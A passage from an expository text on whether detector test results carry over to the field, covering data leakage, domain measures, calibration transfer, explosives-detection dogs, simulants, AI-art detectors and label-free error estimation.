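Accuracy understates the problem because nearly all the errors were missed explosives. Each final test had 50 explosive and 50 harmless samples, and the false-alarm rate averaged 2%. At 80% accuracy, the classifier therefore got about 49 harmless samples right but detected only about 31 of the 50 explosive ones, or 62%. In the worst run, it detected about 16.

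For a scanner that looks for weapons under clothing, leakage can occur when the same people appear in the training and test images. In *MIC*, Baqué, Vignaud and colleagues (2023) describe a microwave scanner they built for people walking past, and a neural network they trained to recognise guns and explosive belts in its images. In an early laboratory test with 20 people, they divided the images at random, 841 for training and 192 for testing. Each person appeared in an average of about 42 training images and 10 test images, and accuracy was 95.8%. When the team put different people in the training and test sets, accuracy fell to about 65%.

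The network might have matched body shapes with the objects those people carried, though the study doesn't establish this. Performance fell more for some objects than for others. When the scanner reported an explosive belt, it was still right about 95% of the time, but it often missed small guns, which were near the limit of its resolution. When the network only had to separate large threats from everything else, it was right over 90% of the time, even with new people.

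The team then scanned 550 people at a metro station in Rome and reported about 95% success. Some of those people had also supplied training images, so the team later retrained the network and tested it on people who weren't in the training data. Accuracy for the main threats was again about 95%. But the second test used more training subjects and based each decision on two successive images, so the result doesn't show that leakage was harmless in the first test.

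Photographs can also share an object and a background. Karwandyar, Pingel and Nikulin (2026), in *Deep Learning and Multiview-Based Detection of Scatterable PFM-1 Landmines*, trained software to find small plastic mines in drone photographs. According to Red Sky Alliance's *detecting plastic butterfly landmines from the air*, the collection has more than 5,800 images of an inert mine on various surfaces around a university campus. The researchers then gathered a separate collection in new places and with new cameras, using the inert mine and 3D-printed copies of it. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing*, reports recall (the share of mines found) and precision (the share of alarms that were mines) for two versions of the software.

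| Training images | Recall, original collection | Recall, separate collection | Precision, original collection | Precision, separate collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mines only | 93% | 24% | 57% | 74% |
| Mines and everyday objects | 85% | 14% | 94% | 80% |

The separate test changed the place, the camera and often the object, so it can't show which change made performance worse. The inert mine has a Cyrillic letter cut into it to mark it as a training device, and the researchers suspect that the software learned to rely on the letter. In the first row, precision rose as recall fell. That could happen if the software gave the new images lower scores overall, in which case a lower threshold might detect some of the missed mines.

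Low recall may still be enough for a first survey, which only has to establish whether an area contains mines. If a field has ten mines and the software finds each with a probability of 24%, independently of the others, it will find at least one 94% of the time, or 78% of the time if the probability is 14%. But the mines in one field share the same grass and light, so the software may well miss all of them.

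### When a new test item is not really new

Guo and colleagues' criticism of scaffold splits suggests that some tests of unfamiliar chemistry actually test interpolation. Whether they do depends on what interpolation means. If it means staying inside the convex hull of the training data, the claim is false for models that use binary fingerprints. Each fingerprint is a corner of a cube with thousands of dimensions, and no corner is a weighted average of other corners, so every molecule with a new fingerprint is outside the hull, even in a random split.

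The claim makes more sense if interpolation means that the training data contains something very similar to the test case. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) measured this similarity for molecules that may block hERG, a protein that helps to control the heartbeat. The median similarity between a test molecule and its nearest training molecule was 0.78 with a random split and 0.66 with a scaffold split. A similarity of 0.66 is about the same as for the two molecules that differ by one atom, although similarities computed from different fingerprints are only roughly comparable. So at least half the scaffold test was close to interpolation in this sense. It was still harder than the random test, with a typical error 31% higher.

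Hossny and colleagues' explosives include clearer cases. RDX and HMX contain the four elements in identical proportions, which are the final classifier's only input. A run that held out RDX but trained on HMX would have tested the classifier on a composition it had already seen. Nitroglycerin and EGDN, another liquid explosive, differ by less than half a percentage point in every element. TATP, by contrast, is the only one of the 22 explosives with no nitrogen, so holding it out does test extrapolation. The average accuracy of 80% combines results for explosives that closely match others in the set and explosives that don't.

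### Matching the distances

Developers should choose test data that differ from the training data as much as the field data do, rather than make the test as hard as possible. Similarly, Guo and colleagues call a split realistic if its training and test molecules differ as much as past training molecules differ from the libraries that companies screen.

Developers can also estimate the error separately at different distances from the training data and weight each estimate by how often that distance occurs in the field, as testers can do with cats and dogs. The following invented figures show how a random split can be too easy and a cluster split too hard for the same model.

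| Distance from training data | Error rate | Share of random test | Share of cluster test | Share of field inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5% | 85% | 0% | 20% |
| Medium | 15% | 12% | 10% | 30% |
| Long | 40% | 3% | 90% | 50% |
| Overall error | | 7.3% | 37.5% | 25.5% |

Measuring the field distances doesn't require labels, so an airport could do it with ordinary swabs. The estimate assumes that inputs at the same distance are equally difficult in the test and in the field, and that the test includes every distance found in the field. The distance measure also has to track errors, and many that chemists use do so only weakly.

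No such calculation is possible for real bombs, but testers can identify what will be new each time the detector is used and keep examples of it out of the training data for testing. A scanner in a metro station scans new people all day, so its test should use people who are absent from the training data. A trace detector will be used on days other than those when its training data were collected, so its test data should also come from different days. It is less certain that the detector will encounter a new explosive, so testers should report results separately for explosives in the training data and those held out.

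## Field conditions that neither training nor testing covered

Developers can leave a batch, a person or an explosive out of training and test on it only if their data contain more than one of that kind. Even a carefully divided data set therefore leaves some field conditions untested, such as a spectrometer the developers haven't bought yet or a future harvest. A domain measure would detect some of these conditions and miss others.

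### A different instrument

A near-infrared spectrometer measures how much light a sample absorbs at each wavelength, and a calibration converts the spectrum into a quantity such as the moisture content of butter. Chemists usually develop the calibration on a stable benchtop instrument. If they apply it to spectra from a handheld one, differences in the detector and optics cause errors in the moisture reading.

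Suppose a calibration uses one wavelength and gives moisture as 1 + 30a percent, where a is the absorbance on the benchtop instrument. A handheld instrument reads 0.9a + 0.08 for the same sample. The following table shows the resulting errors and two ways to correct them.

| Benchtop reading | Handheld reading | Correct moisture | Handheld, uncorrected | Average difference subtracted | Straight-line correction |
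|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.44 | 13.0% | 14.2% | 13.3% | 13.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.53 | 16.0% | 16.9% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 19.0% | 19.6% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| Typical error (percentage points) | | | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0 |

Chemists call this kind of correction calibration transfer and usually estimate it from samples measured on both instruments. *From Benchtop to Handheld Systems* (Serva, Calore and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods on butter, using one benchtop spectrometer and three handheld ones.

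| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Spectral bias correction | Adds the average difference between the instruments at each wavelength |
| Shenk–Westerhaus standardization | Fits a straight line between the two instruments' readings at each wavelength |
| Piecewise direct standardization | Predicts each handheld reading from several neighbouring benchtop wavelengths, which also allows for small shifts in wavelength |
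| Direct standardization | Predicts each handheld reading from the whole benchtop spectrum |
| Dynamic orthogonal projection | Finds the main patterns by which the instruments differ and removes them from every spectrum |

Direct standardization is the most flexible way to convert one spectrum into another, but it needs a great many coefficients. The instruments shared 250 wavelengths, so the conversion has 250 × 250 = 62,500 coefficients, and the team estimated them from 20 samples. They used ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, to keep the estimates stable. Dynamic orthogonal projection has a different weakness. If P is a matrix whose columns are the main patterns of difference, the method replaces each spectrum x with

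x − PPᵀx

This also removes any chemical information that happens to follow the same patterns.

For the first four methods, the team converted 50 benchtop spectra into handheld form and fitted a new calibration to them. They added 10 spectra of samples with known composition, measured on the handheld instrument, and tested the result on 19 other samples. The table gives averages over 32 properties, including moisture, fat and individual fatty acids, using the best method for each.

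| Handheld instrument | Correlation of its raw spectra with the benchtop's | Variation explained after transfer | Typical error after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 0.94 | 62% | 0.29 |
| JDSU | 0.98 | 57% | 0.29 |
| ISC | 0.92 | 35% | 0.41 |

For 30 of the 32 properties, the best handheld model had a smaller error than the benchtop model. However, the team chose the best of three instruments and many combinations of settings by comparing errors on the same 19 samples, so some of these results were probably due to chance. The evidence that transfer depends on the instrument is more convincing, because the ISC did worse on average even though its results benefited from the same selection.

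A domain measure might not detect an uncorrected instrument. In the one-wavelength example, two of the three handheld readings fall within the benchtop range of 0.40 to 0.60, yet both give the wrong moisture. The correlation between the two instruments' readings is exactly 1, because offsets and changes of scale don't affect correlation. With a full spectrum, the Q residual would reveal an instrument error that adds a pattern no butter produces, but not one that looks like extra water.

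The reference substance in an ion mobility spectrometer provides a simple calibration transfer by correcting all the drift times together. A classifier that uses the whole spectrum may also be sensitive to the height and width of peaks. To correct for differences in these between two machines, a manufacturer would need to measure the same samples on both, using samples with peaks in the regions where explosives produce them. The manufacturer would learn little about how either machine responds to RDX from measuring twenty blank swabs.

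### A new season

Calibration transfer can't correct for a change in the butter itself, because both instruments respond to it. *Microfluidics-Integrated Spectroscopic Technologies for Food Safety and Quality Assessment* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists batch, plant variety, origin, temperature and the instrument among the causes of variation that a food model has to separate from the substance of interest.

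Cows that move from winter feed to fresh pasture produce milk with different fats. Serva and colleagues covered this change by collecting samples from October 2023 to September 2024, but this was only one year. They chose their subsets to cover the range of spectra, so the 19 test samples came from the same year as the calibration samples and probably from many of the same dairies. They warn against extrapolating the results of their combined models to new production batches.

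Some calibrations cover even less variation. *Analysis of Thymoquinone Content in Black Cumin Seeds Using Near-Infrared Reflectance Spectroscopy* describes one based on 288 samples, all harvested in 2021. A model trained on such data can learn to ignore whatever varied among those plants, but there is no way to tell from the data how a wetter or drier year would affect its predictions.

The usual remedy is to analyse a few samples from the new harvest in the laboratory and update the calibration. Suppose the old calibration now reads 0.8 percentage points too high on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. The typical error is √(0.8² + 0.3²) = 0.85. If a chemist estimates the offset from 10 new samples and subtracts it, the typical error falls to about 0.31.

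Whether a domain measure would detect a new season depends on what changed. A compound absent from the 2021 seeds could raise Q, but a change in the relationship between two familiar compounds might leave every spectrum looking ordinary.

### Simulated training data

When real samples are scarce, developers can simulate them. Radiation detectors are a good test of this approach because the physics is well understood. A radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, and a detector counts how many arrive at each energy. Security officers use the resulting spectrum to identify the isotope.

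In *The Evaluation of Machine Learning Techniques for Isotope Identification*, Fjeldsted, Morrow and colleagues (2024) trained four types of classifier on 200,000 simulated spectra. Each spectrum represented 30 seconds of measurement and contained a random mixture of three isotopes out of 26. The simulated source was always 10 centimetres from the detector, without shielding, against the natural background radiation of Albuquerque. The team then tested the classifiers on 12 data sets, one with the same conditions and 11 that differed in distance, shielding or background, or that used real measurements.

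They also measured how far each test condition was from the training condition. To compare a noise-free training spectrum S with a noisy spectrum x, they used a Jensen–Shannon measure,

JSD(S, x) = ½ KL(S‖C) + ½ KL(x‖C), with C = (S + x)/2

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of two distributions. JSD is 0 when the spectra have the same shape. Noise makes it positive even if nothing else has changed, so the team subtracted the value that noise alone produces:

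dissimilarity = |average JSD(S, test spectra) − average JSD(S, training spectra)| / standard deviation of JSD(S, training spectra)

For example, if spectra from the training condition average 0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.001, and test spectra average 0.050, the dissimilarity is 30. The team computed the dissimilarity separately for each isotope, using spectra that contained only that isotope.

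Changing the background to that of Washington or Pittsburgh hardly affected the dissimilarity, and all four classifiers kept an F1 score above 0.75. Moving the source farther away had a much larger effect. At 50 centimetres, only the random forest still averaged above 0.75, and the neural network, which had done well at 10 centimetres, averaged below 0.5. At 100 centimetres, no classifier reached 0.75 for any isotope.

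F1 generally fell as dissimilarity rose, but with many exceptions. More than half of the isotopes still had an F1 above 0.75 with at least one classifier when dissimilarity exceeded 100. Heavy shielding greatly changed the spectra of palladium-103 and cadmium-109, which emit low-energy gamma rays. At least one classifier could still identify the palladium, but the classifiers became much worse at identifying the cadmium. A warning based on dissimilarity would have been justified for cadmium but unnecessary for palladium.

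Dissimilarity also combines two problems that need different solutions. Shielding changes the shape of the spectrum, so a developer could add shielded examples to the training data. Distance mostly reduces the number of gamma rays that reach the detector. The average spectrum had 13,668 counts at 10 centimetres, 2,138 at 50 and 1,683 at 100. The simulated background rate would account for about 1,500 counts at each distance, leaving roughly 12,200, 640 and 180 from the three isotopes together. More training data may help a classifier use 180 counts better, but it can't increase the count. An officer could do that by moving closer or measuring for longer.

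The team tested the simulation by measuring real sources of four isotopes, alone and in combination, with the same model of detector that they had simulated. Even at 10 centimetres without shielding, the real spectra differed greatly from the simulated ones. However, the real sources were about 3 to 20 times weaker than the simulated ones, so some of the difference came from noise rather than faults in the simulation. Classification results varied widely. For instance, one classifier did very well on cobalt-60 inside a lead container, while another did badly on barium-133 behind concrete.

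*Comparative study of machine learning and statistical methods for automatic identification* (2025) left out gain shift, a change in the detector's energy scale that a change in temperature can cause, because operators have ways to correct it. Its results therefore don't cover the further mismatch that arises when operators don't apply the correction.

The dissimilarity measure would have shown developers that several of the test conditions, including the real measurements, were unfamiliar. It would be less useful to an officer with a single unknown spectrum, because it compares groups of spectra from a known isotope. The officer would need a measure such as Q, which applies to one spectrum at a time.

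Developers who have some real spectra can use them together with simulated ones. In *Enhancing radioisotope identification in gamma spectra via supervised domain adaptation* (2024), classifiers trained on simulated spectra and then adjusted on data from the target setting outperformed classifiers trained on either kind of data alone. The advantage was clearest with about 100 to 100,000 target spectra.

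### Too much explosive

Detection dogs are trained on examples, so a dog, like a classifier, can face a threat outside its training data. *Case Study* (Aviles-Rosa, McGuinness and Hall, 2021) investigated why two certified explosives dogs had sniffed an abandoned bag and not alerted. The bag contained 13 kilograms of a mixture of ammonium nitrate and fuel oil. The dogs' agency normally trained them on 30 grams of a similar mixture, less than 1/400 of that amount.

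The agency tested all seven of its dogs in one day. The dogs searched four bags in an open field, one at a time, and their handlers didn't know what the bags contained. One held the confiscated explosive, two held only newspaper, and the last held the usual training sample. In later searches, the samples were in a row of boxes or bags.

| Search | Explosive | Amount | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bags in a field | Usual training sample | 30 g | 7 of 7 |
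| Separate bags in a field | Confiscated | 13 kg | 2 of 7 |
| Row of five boxes, two trials per dog | Usual training sample | 30 g | 14 of 14 |
| Row of five boxes, two trials per dog | Confiscated | 30 g | 10 of 14 |
| Row of three bags, after training on 30 g of the confiscated explosive | Confiscated | 13 kg | 3 of 7, then 5 of 7, then 6 of 7 |

Two dogs alerted to the 13 kilograms, but this is weak evidence of detection because both also alerted to at least one bag of newspaper. The other five dogs ignored all three unfamiliar bags. The unusual setting can't explain this, because every dog found the training sample in the same field.

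The confiscated explosive was also slightly unfamiliar to the dogs because it contained a thickener. They alerted to 30 grams of it less reliably than to their usual sample, although the difference was not statistically significant. In the last experiment, each dog therefore first trained on 30 grams of the confiscated explosive until it had found it three times in a row. On the first trial with the 13 kilograms, three of the seven dogs chose the right bag out of three, and random choice would have produced two or three correct answers. Two of those three were the dogs from the original incident, which had already encountered the large sample more often than the others.

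The dogs then improved as their handlers rewarded correct alerts. This shows that they could learn to respond to that bag, but not that they would respond to 13 kilograms of another explosive or to 5 kilograms of the same one.

Aviles-Rosa and colleagues suggest that the larger amount smelled like a different substance. Laboratory work had found that dogs recognise a familiar odour over a roughly tenfold change in concentration, and people describe some odours differently at different strengths. But the team didn't measure the concentration of the odour. A bag traps some of the odour, and 433 times the mass may not release 433 times the vapour. The sizes of the effects are also uncertain because the study used only seven dogs, with a few trials each.

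Even so, the results cast doubt on the common assumption in detector testing that a detector able to find a small amount of a threat will also find larger amounts. Testers look for the smallest amount a detector can find because the probability of detection usually rises with the amount. If that probability can fall again at large amounts, they need to test those too.

The range of amounts used in training is a simple domain measure, and it would have excluded 13 kilograms. The handlers couldn't have applied it on the day because they didn't know what was in the bag, but the agency could have seen beforehand from its training records that the dogs rarely worked with large amounts. With an instrument, T-squared can flag an unusually strong signal even when nobody knows the amount.

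### Certification tests and realistic searches

In *Explosive detection canines in the field*, Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025) asked whether a certification test predicts how dogs perform in realistic searches. They tested 56 working dogs and their handlers at three sites in the United States. The certification test followed a published American standard, with searches of rooms, vehicles, parcels and baggage. The realistic searches included piles of luggage, people carrying bags, and explosive residue inside a pressure cooker.

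None of the teams met the standard, which requires at least 90% correct alerts and less than 10% false ones. The best team found 88% of the explosives, with 6% false alerts. At two of the sites, teams did about equally well in the certification and realistic searches, and at the third they did significantly better in the certification searches. Across all sites, the eight strongest teams averaged 79% in certification searches and 86% in realistic ones. Teams that were weak in one type of search tended to be weak in the other.

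Karpinsky and colleagues conclude that certification results may predict how well teams perform in operations. The study supports this for differences between teams, but both parts took place over the same two days, and every explosive in the realistic part also appeared in the certification part. No single sample weighed more than 115 grams, so a good score in either part would not show how well a team would perform on a 13-kilogram bag.

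In the parcel searches, a detail as small as tape seemed to affect the results. At one site, the testers sealed the boxes with tape, and only 5% of 20 teams found one of the explosives on the first day. On the second day, 67% of 12 teams found it. At another site, where the testers folded the boxes shut without tape, the figures were 70% and 100%. The two sites tested different dogs, so the tape may not explain the whole gap. Many handlers at the first site said they didn't normally train with closed boxes, although a real parcel bomb would almost certainly be sealed.

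Practice probably explains much of the improvement. The evaluators told handlers whether each alert was correct, which gave them a chance to reward the dogs. Eight of the 20 teams also missed the second day's parcel search, which could have changed the average. Dogs at the third site didn't improve in the same way, and their detection of one explosive fell from 92% to 35%.

The false alerts suggest that some dogs had learned the wrong cue. Marker pens and anti-static bags had the highest false-alert rates of the harmless items. Trainers use the pens to label containers of explosive and the bags to store it, so these smells often accompany a reward during training. If a test also uses the bags for its explosives, a dog could score well by finding the packaging but might miss a real bomb that doesn't have it.

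No one has a numerical domain measure for a dog, but a training log can partly substitute for one. If the log listed the explosives, amounts and containers that the dog had worked with, a supervisor could compare it with the planned search and notice that the dog had not trained with taped boxes. The supervisor probably couldn't tell from the log that the dog had learned to associate marker pens with explosives. To check for that, trainers need to put out clean pens and bags without explosives and see whether the dog alerts.

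### Simulants that match the wrong properties

Testers often can't take real explosives into an airport, so they use simulants. For X-ray scanners, a simulant traditionally has to match the explosive's density and effective atomic number, an average that reflects how its elements absorb X-rays. The Transportation Security Laboratory, the US government laboratory that tests explosives detection systems, has become concerned that matching these two properties is not enough. A learned detector may also use a material's internal structure, such as its grains or bubbles, which density and effective atomic number don't describe.

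The concern rests on an argument with three premises.

1. A simulant matches an explosive in density and effective atomic number.
2. The detector's alarm metric also depends on texture, meaning how brightness varies from point to point in the X-ray image.
3. The simulant and the explosive have different textures.

If all three are true, the detector may respond differently to the two materials, so its results with the simulant may not apply to the explosive.

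The laboratory can check the first premise by measuring both materials. Whether the second holds depends on the detector. Laboratory researchers have sorted materials in scanner images by texture, first using 22 statistics and later 112, and have also used features from inside a neural network. They tested the later methods on 50 powders, liquids, putties and emulsions. This work shows that a detector could learn from texture, but not that any particular commercial detector relies on it. Testers could check a given detector by scanning materials with the same density and atomic number but different textures, and seeing whether the alarm metric changes.

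The third premise needs checking for each simulant. The researchers measure the texture of the real explosive many times, find the region where most of its readings fall, and check whether the simulant falls inside it. This is a domain measure with the explosive as its reference data. It can expose a poor simulant, but a pass is weaker evidence that the simulant is good, because the manufacturer's software may use features that the laboratory didn't measure.

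A test could understate or overstate how well a detector will work in the field. Suppose a detector gives a material 5 points for the right density and atomic number and up to 3 for the right texture, and alarms above 6. If its developers trained it on a grainy explosive, the explosive scores 8 and a smooth simulant might score 5.5, so the detector fails a test that uses the simulant even though it would catch the explosive. If they trained it on the smooth simulant instead, the scores are reversed, and the detector passes the test but misses the real explosive.

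In the second case, a domain measure would not flag the test samples, because they would match the training data. It could flag the real explosive in the field if it included texture. A measure based only on density and atomic number would accept both materials in either case.

Dogs trained on one material can similarly fail to detect another with the same main ingredient. Aviles-Rosa and colleagues cite a study in which 87% of Labradors trained on potassium chlorate did not respond to explosive mixtures containing it. In another, fewer than 64% of dogs trained on laboratory-grade ammonium nitrate responded better than chance to the fertiliser grade or to mixtures.

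### A new kind of target

Software that detects AI-generated art will encounter images from new generators, much as an explosives detector will encounter new explosives. In *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) trained five detectors on human paintings and images from two older generators, then tested them on 10,000 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a newer generator with a different design. To keep the subjects and styles similar, they used software to describe 10,000 human paintings outside the training data and gave the descriptions to the generator.

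Each detector used an existing image-recognition network to compute descriptors, then took a weighted sum of them. The team set the thresholds on images from the older generators and didn't change them afterwards.

| Network | AI images detected, older generators | AI images detected, new generator | False alarms on human art in the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.7% | 56.8% | 0.2% |
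| ConvNeXt-Base | 97.3% | 55.6% | 2.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 94.8% | 47.5% | 4.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.2% | 46.2% | 3.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 92.9% | 41.9% | 8.2% |

The false-alarm rates were within about half a percentage point of those in the original test, because the human paintings hadn't changed. This is worrying for anyone who monitors a detector by investigating its alarms. In the new test, 99.7% of the images the best detector flagged were AI-generated, and checking them would not reveal that it had missed 43% of the new images.

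Part of the problem was the threshold. The best detector still gave a new AI image a higher score than a human painting 96.6% of the time. Its operators could use human paintings alone to lower the threshold until false alarms on human art reached, say, 2%. They would probably catch many more of the new images, but they wouldn't know how many without examples from the new generator.

Thakur and colleagues did not compute a domain measure, but their results suggest that distance from the training data would have missed many of the errors. They plotted the descriptors in two dimensions and found that the new images overlapped heavily with human paintings. The training data contained 35,000 human paintings, so a new image that resembled them would be close to the training data. Such plots can distort distances, so this is weak evidence. The detectors' confidence might have revealed some errors,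 because their scores were much more spread out for the new images than for the older ones.

Comparing whole groups of images would have given a clearer warning. The kernel inception distance, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of images, was 0.018 between the new images and the human paintings, but almost 0 between two random halves of the human set. However, this comparison requires a collection of images from the new generator, and anyone who has one can run the detector on it directly.

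Distance was a much better warning sign in a chemical example. In *Active Learning Improves Ionization Efficiency Predictions and Quantification in Nontargeted LC/HRMS*, Wang, Amini and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts how strongly a mass spectrometer responds to a substance. Chemists need this figure to convert a signal into a concentration when they have no pure sample of the substance. The model had been trained on 81 chemicals, mostly carboxylic acids and phenols, and the team applied it to 369 others, including pesticides, drugs, natural products and persistent industrial pollutants.

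The average distance from a chemical to its five nearest neighbours in the training set was below 16.7 for 95% of the training chemicals and never above 21.5, but it reached 59.4 among the new chemicals. The model's typical error on the new chemicals was 1.68 powers of ten, or a factor of about 48. Its prediction intervals, a measure of its uncertainty, widened up to a distance of about 20 and then levelled off, so beyond that point their width could not separate unfamiliar chemicals from very unfamiliar ones, as distance still could.

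The team then added some of the new chemicals to the training data and tested the model on others. Adding measurements for roughly 20 chemicals, about 6% of those available, reduced the typical error to a factor of about 17 (1.22 to 1.25 powers of ten). Choosing them at random worked about as well as most of the more elaborate strategies, which suggests that including any examples of the new kinds mattered more than finding the best ones.

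Finally, Wang and colleagues retrained the model on all the new data and used it to estimate the concentrations of five substances in an extract of lesser galangal, a relative of ginger. The average error fell from a factor of 4.1 to 2.9. Most estimates were reasonably close, but the estimate for one substance was about 80 times too high before retraining and still nearly 40 times too high afterward.

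## Checking whether a test result carries over to the field

Within a week, an airport can collect thousands of unlabelled swabs from ordinary travellers and compare them with the swabs from a test campaign. The reference should be the test data, because the comparison is meant to show whether anyone has checked the classifier's answers on similar inputs. Distance from the training data shows only whether the classifier has learned from such inputs.

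### Comparing two whole data sets

The simplest comparison uses coverage, the share of swabs that fall within the classifier's domain. Testers choose a domain measure, such as the average distance to the five nearest test swabs, and set its threshold so that 95% of new swabs from the test population fall within the domain. If only 88% of 1,000 field swabs do, the two populations differ, because chance alone would rarely bring coverage below 93%.

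High coverage is weaker evidence that the populations match. If every field swab is as greasy as the greasiest tenth of the test swabs, the measure may still accept nearly all of them, even though the detector is now used only on the hardest part of the population the testers sampled.

Another comparison uses the alarm metric. Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024), in *Combine and Conquer*, apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to a single score computed for each input. If F(t) is the share of inputs that score t or less, the test statistic is the largest gap between the two data sets:

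D = max over t of |F_field(t) − F_test(t)|

With n test inputs and m field inputs, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 · √(1/n + 1/m). In the earlier example of rising false alarms, harmless swabs averaged 2 in the test and 3 in the field, with a wider spread. The true gap between those distributions is 0.41. With 60 blanks and 1,000 field swabs, the limit is 0.18, so this comparison would almost certainly detect the change.

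The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test often misses changes that affect only a few inputs. Suppose 5% of travellers start using a new hand cream that scores 7, above the alarm threshold of 5, and nothing else changes. The false-alarm rate rises from 0.01% to 5%, but the gap between the two score distributions is only 0.05. With 1,000 swabs in each set, the gap must exceed 0.06 for the test to detect a change, so it would usually miss this one. Counting alarms would reveal the change, because there would be about 50 when the testers expected none.

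With very large samples, the test can instead flag shifts too small to matter. With 100,000 swabs in each set, it can detect a shift of about 0.01 points in the average score, which has almost no effect on false alarms. Dadalto and colleagues note that some shifts are harmless and that operators should look for those that damage performance. They also combine up to 14 scores, because each can miss changes that another detects. Running 14 independent tests at the 5% level would raise at least one false warning about half the time, so they merge the results into a single test.

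Testers can also train a second classifier to tell test swabs from field swabs, then try it on swabs left out of its training. If the two sets come from the same population, it can do no better than guessing. Suppose it is given 500 swabs from each set and sorts 580 of the 1,000 correctly. Guessing would give about 500, with a standard deviation of 16, so the sets differ. This method uses the whole spectrum and can detect changes that don't affect the alarm metric, including irrelevant ones such as a new brand of cloth.

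The best possible accuracy for a classifier that tells test data from field data is ½ + ½ · TV, where TV is the total variation distance between them, which limits how far detection can fall. An accuracy of 58% therefore implies a distance of at least 0.16, or 0.11 after allowing for chance. This is only a lower limit, because a better classifier might tell the sets apart more often. A guarantee about field performance needs an upper limit, which this method doesn't give.

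### What harmless swabs reveal about threats

If one swab in 100,000 carries explosive, a collection of 10,000 field swabs has about a 10% chance of containing any threats. Testers should therefore compare field swabs only with the harmless test swabs. If half the test swabs are threats, comparing the field swabs with the whole test set will produce a gap of about 0.5 even when nothing has gone wrong.

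A match between harmless swabs from the field and the laboratory supports the measured false-alarm rate. It is only weak evidence about detection, because the field threats could be a different explosive or a much smaller amount. A mismatch is more informative because it can cast doubt on the detection rate too. If travellers' swabs are greasier than the laboratory's blanks, swabs from a bomb-maker's luggage are probably greasier as well.

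Testers can add known amounts of explosive to ordinary airport swabs. These samples have known labels and realistic backgrounds, which removes one source of mismatch between the test and the field. The testers still have to choose the explosive and the amount, and a drop of solution may not behave like residue from someone's fingers.

### Reweighting the trials

Testers can correct the proportions of a test by weighting its trials, as in the example of cats and dogs. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the general method, importance weighting. The weight of an input x is

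w(x) = p_field(x) / p_test(x)

and the weighted alarm rate is the total weight of the trials that ended in an alarm, divided by the total weight of all trials. For harmless swabs, the classifier that tells test from field data can supply the weights. If its developers trained it on equal numbers of each and it gives a swab an 80% chance of coming from the field, the weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. For threats, someone has to estimate the field proportions by judgement.

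Suppose a campaign has 60 threat trials, 54 on clean swabs and 6 on greasy ones, and experts think 55% of field threats would be on greasy swabs. Each clean trial gets a weight of 0.45/0.90 = 0.5 and each greasy trial a weight of 0.55/0.10 = 5.5. If the detector misses one greasy sample, the unweighted detection rate is 98.3% and the weighted rate is 90.8%. If it misses one clean sample instead, the weighted rate is 99.2%.

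If every trial ended in an alarm, the weighted rate is 100% whatever the weights are. The mismatch affects only the uncertainty, which testers often summarise by the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 60² / (54 · 0.5² + 6 · 5.5²) = 3,600/195 ≈ 18

With 18 effective trials instead of 60, the 95% lower bound falls from 95.1% to about 85%. Even 85% is too high here. A detector that finds every threat on clean swabs but only 61% of those on greasy ones has a 5% chance of a perfect test score, yet it would find only 78% of threats in the field. The six greasy-swab trials carry more than half the weight, so the testers would learn far more by testing another 20 greasy swabs than from any calculation.

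Weighting can't help with a kind of sample that the test left out. If the campaign had no wet swabs, the testers have no wet-swab trials to weight more heavily.

The method also assumes covariate shift, so it can fail if a faulty instrument changes what a reading means. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) shows how to estimate detection and false-alarm rates under this assumption by combining labelled and unlabelled data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* addresses cases where the population and the quality of the data change at the same time.

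### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods are designed to estimate a classifier's error rate in the field from its outputs alone. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, compared some of them on 71 recordings from a radar aimed at the sea off Yantai, China. Each recording was about a minute long, and all were made over three days. The targets included cargo ships and two steel buoys. The waves also produced echoes, which changed with the weather.

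The team trained a detector on one recording and estimated its error rate on each of the other 70, then repeated this for seven more training recordings. They used the true labels only to check the estimates. The table gives the average difference between the estimated and true error rates, in percentage points. Each range of true error rates has equal weight in the average, so high error rates count as much as low ones, even if few recordings had them.

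| Method | How it estimates the error rate | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Averages the probability that the detector gives to its answer being wrong | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Thresholded confidence | Finds the confidence level below which the share of validation inputs equals the known error rate, then counts the field inputs below it | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| Score reweighting | Reweights the known errors to match the scores seen in the field | 32.0 | 36.0 |
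| Optimal transport | Compares the reported probabilities with the class proportions in the original data | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Thresholded optimal transport | Makes the same comparison, then counts the inputs with a large mismatch | 2.2 | 6.2 |

The three methods in the upper rows did worst on the recordings where the detector made the most errors, because the detector remained confident in its wrong answers. An operator relying on these methods would have had the least warning on those recordings.

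A simple case shows why optimal transport did better. Suppose half the original echoes came from targets. In rough seas, the detector reports targets in only 10% of echoes, and it is 99% confident in every answer. Average confidence therefore gives an estimated error rate of 1%. But if half the echoes still come from targets, at least 40% of the answers must be wrong. Optimal transport matches the reported probabilities to the expected labels with the smallest total difference between them. The average difference is its estimate of the error rate, which here is 0.6 · 0.01 + 0.4 · 0.99, or 40.2%.

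The method assumes that the class proportions stay the same. This was probably close to true for a radar that watched the same buoys for three days, but it is badly wrong for an airport, where half the training swabs may be threats and almost none of the field swabs are. The airport could instead assume that every field swab is harmless. The estimated error rate is then the average threat probability that the classifier reports, which is a rough guide to false alarms but gives no information about misses.

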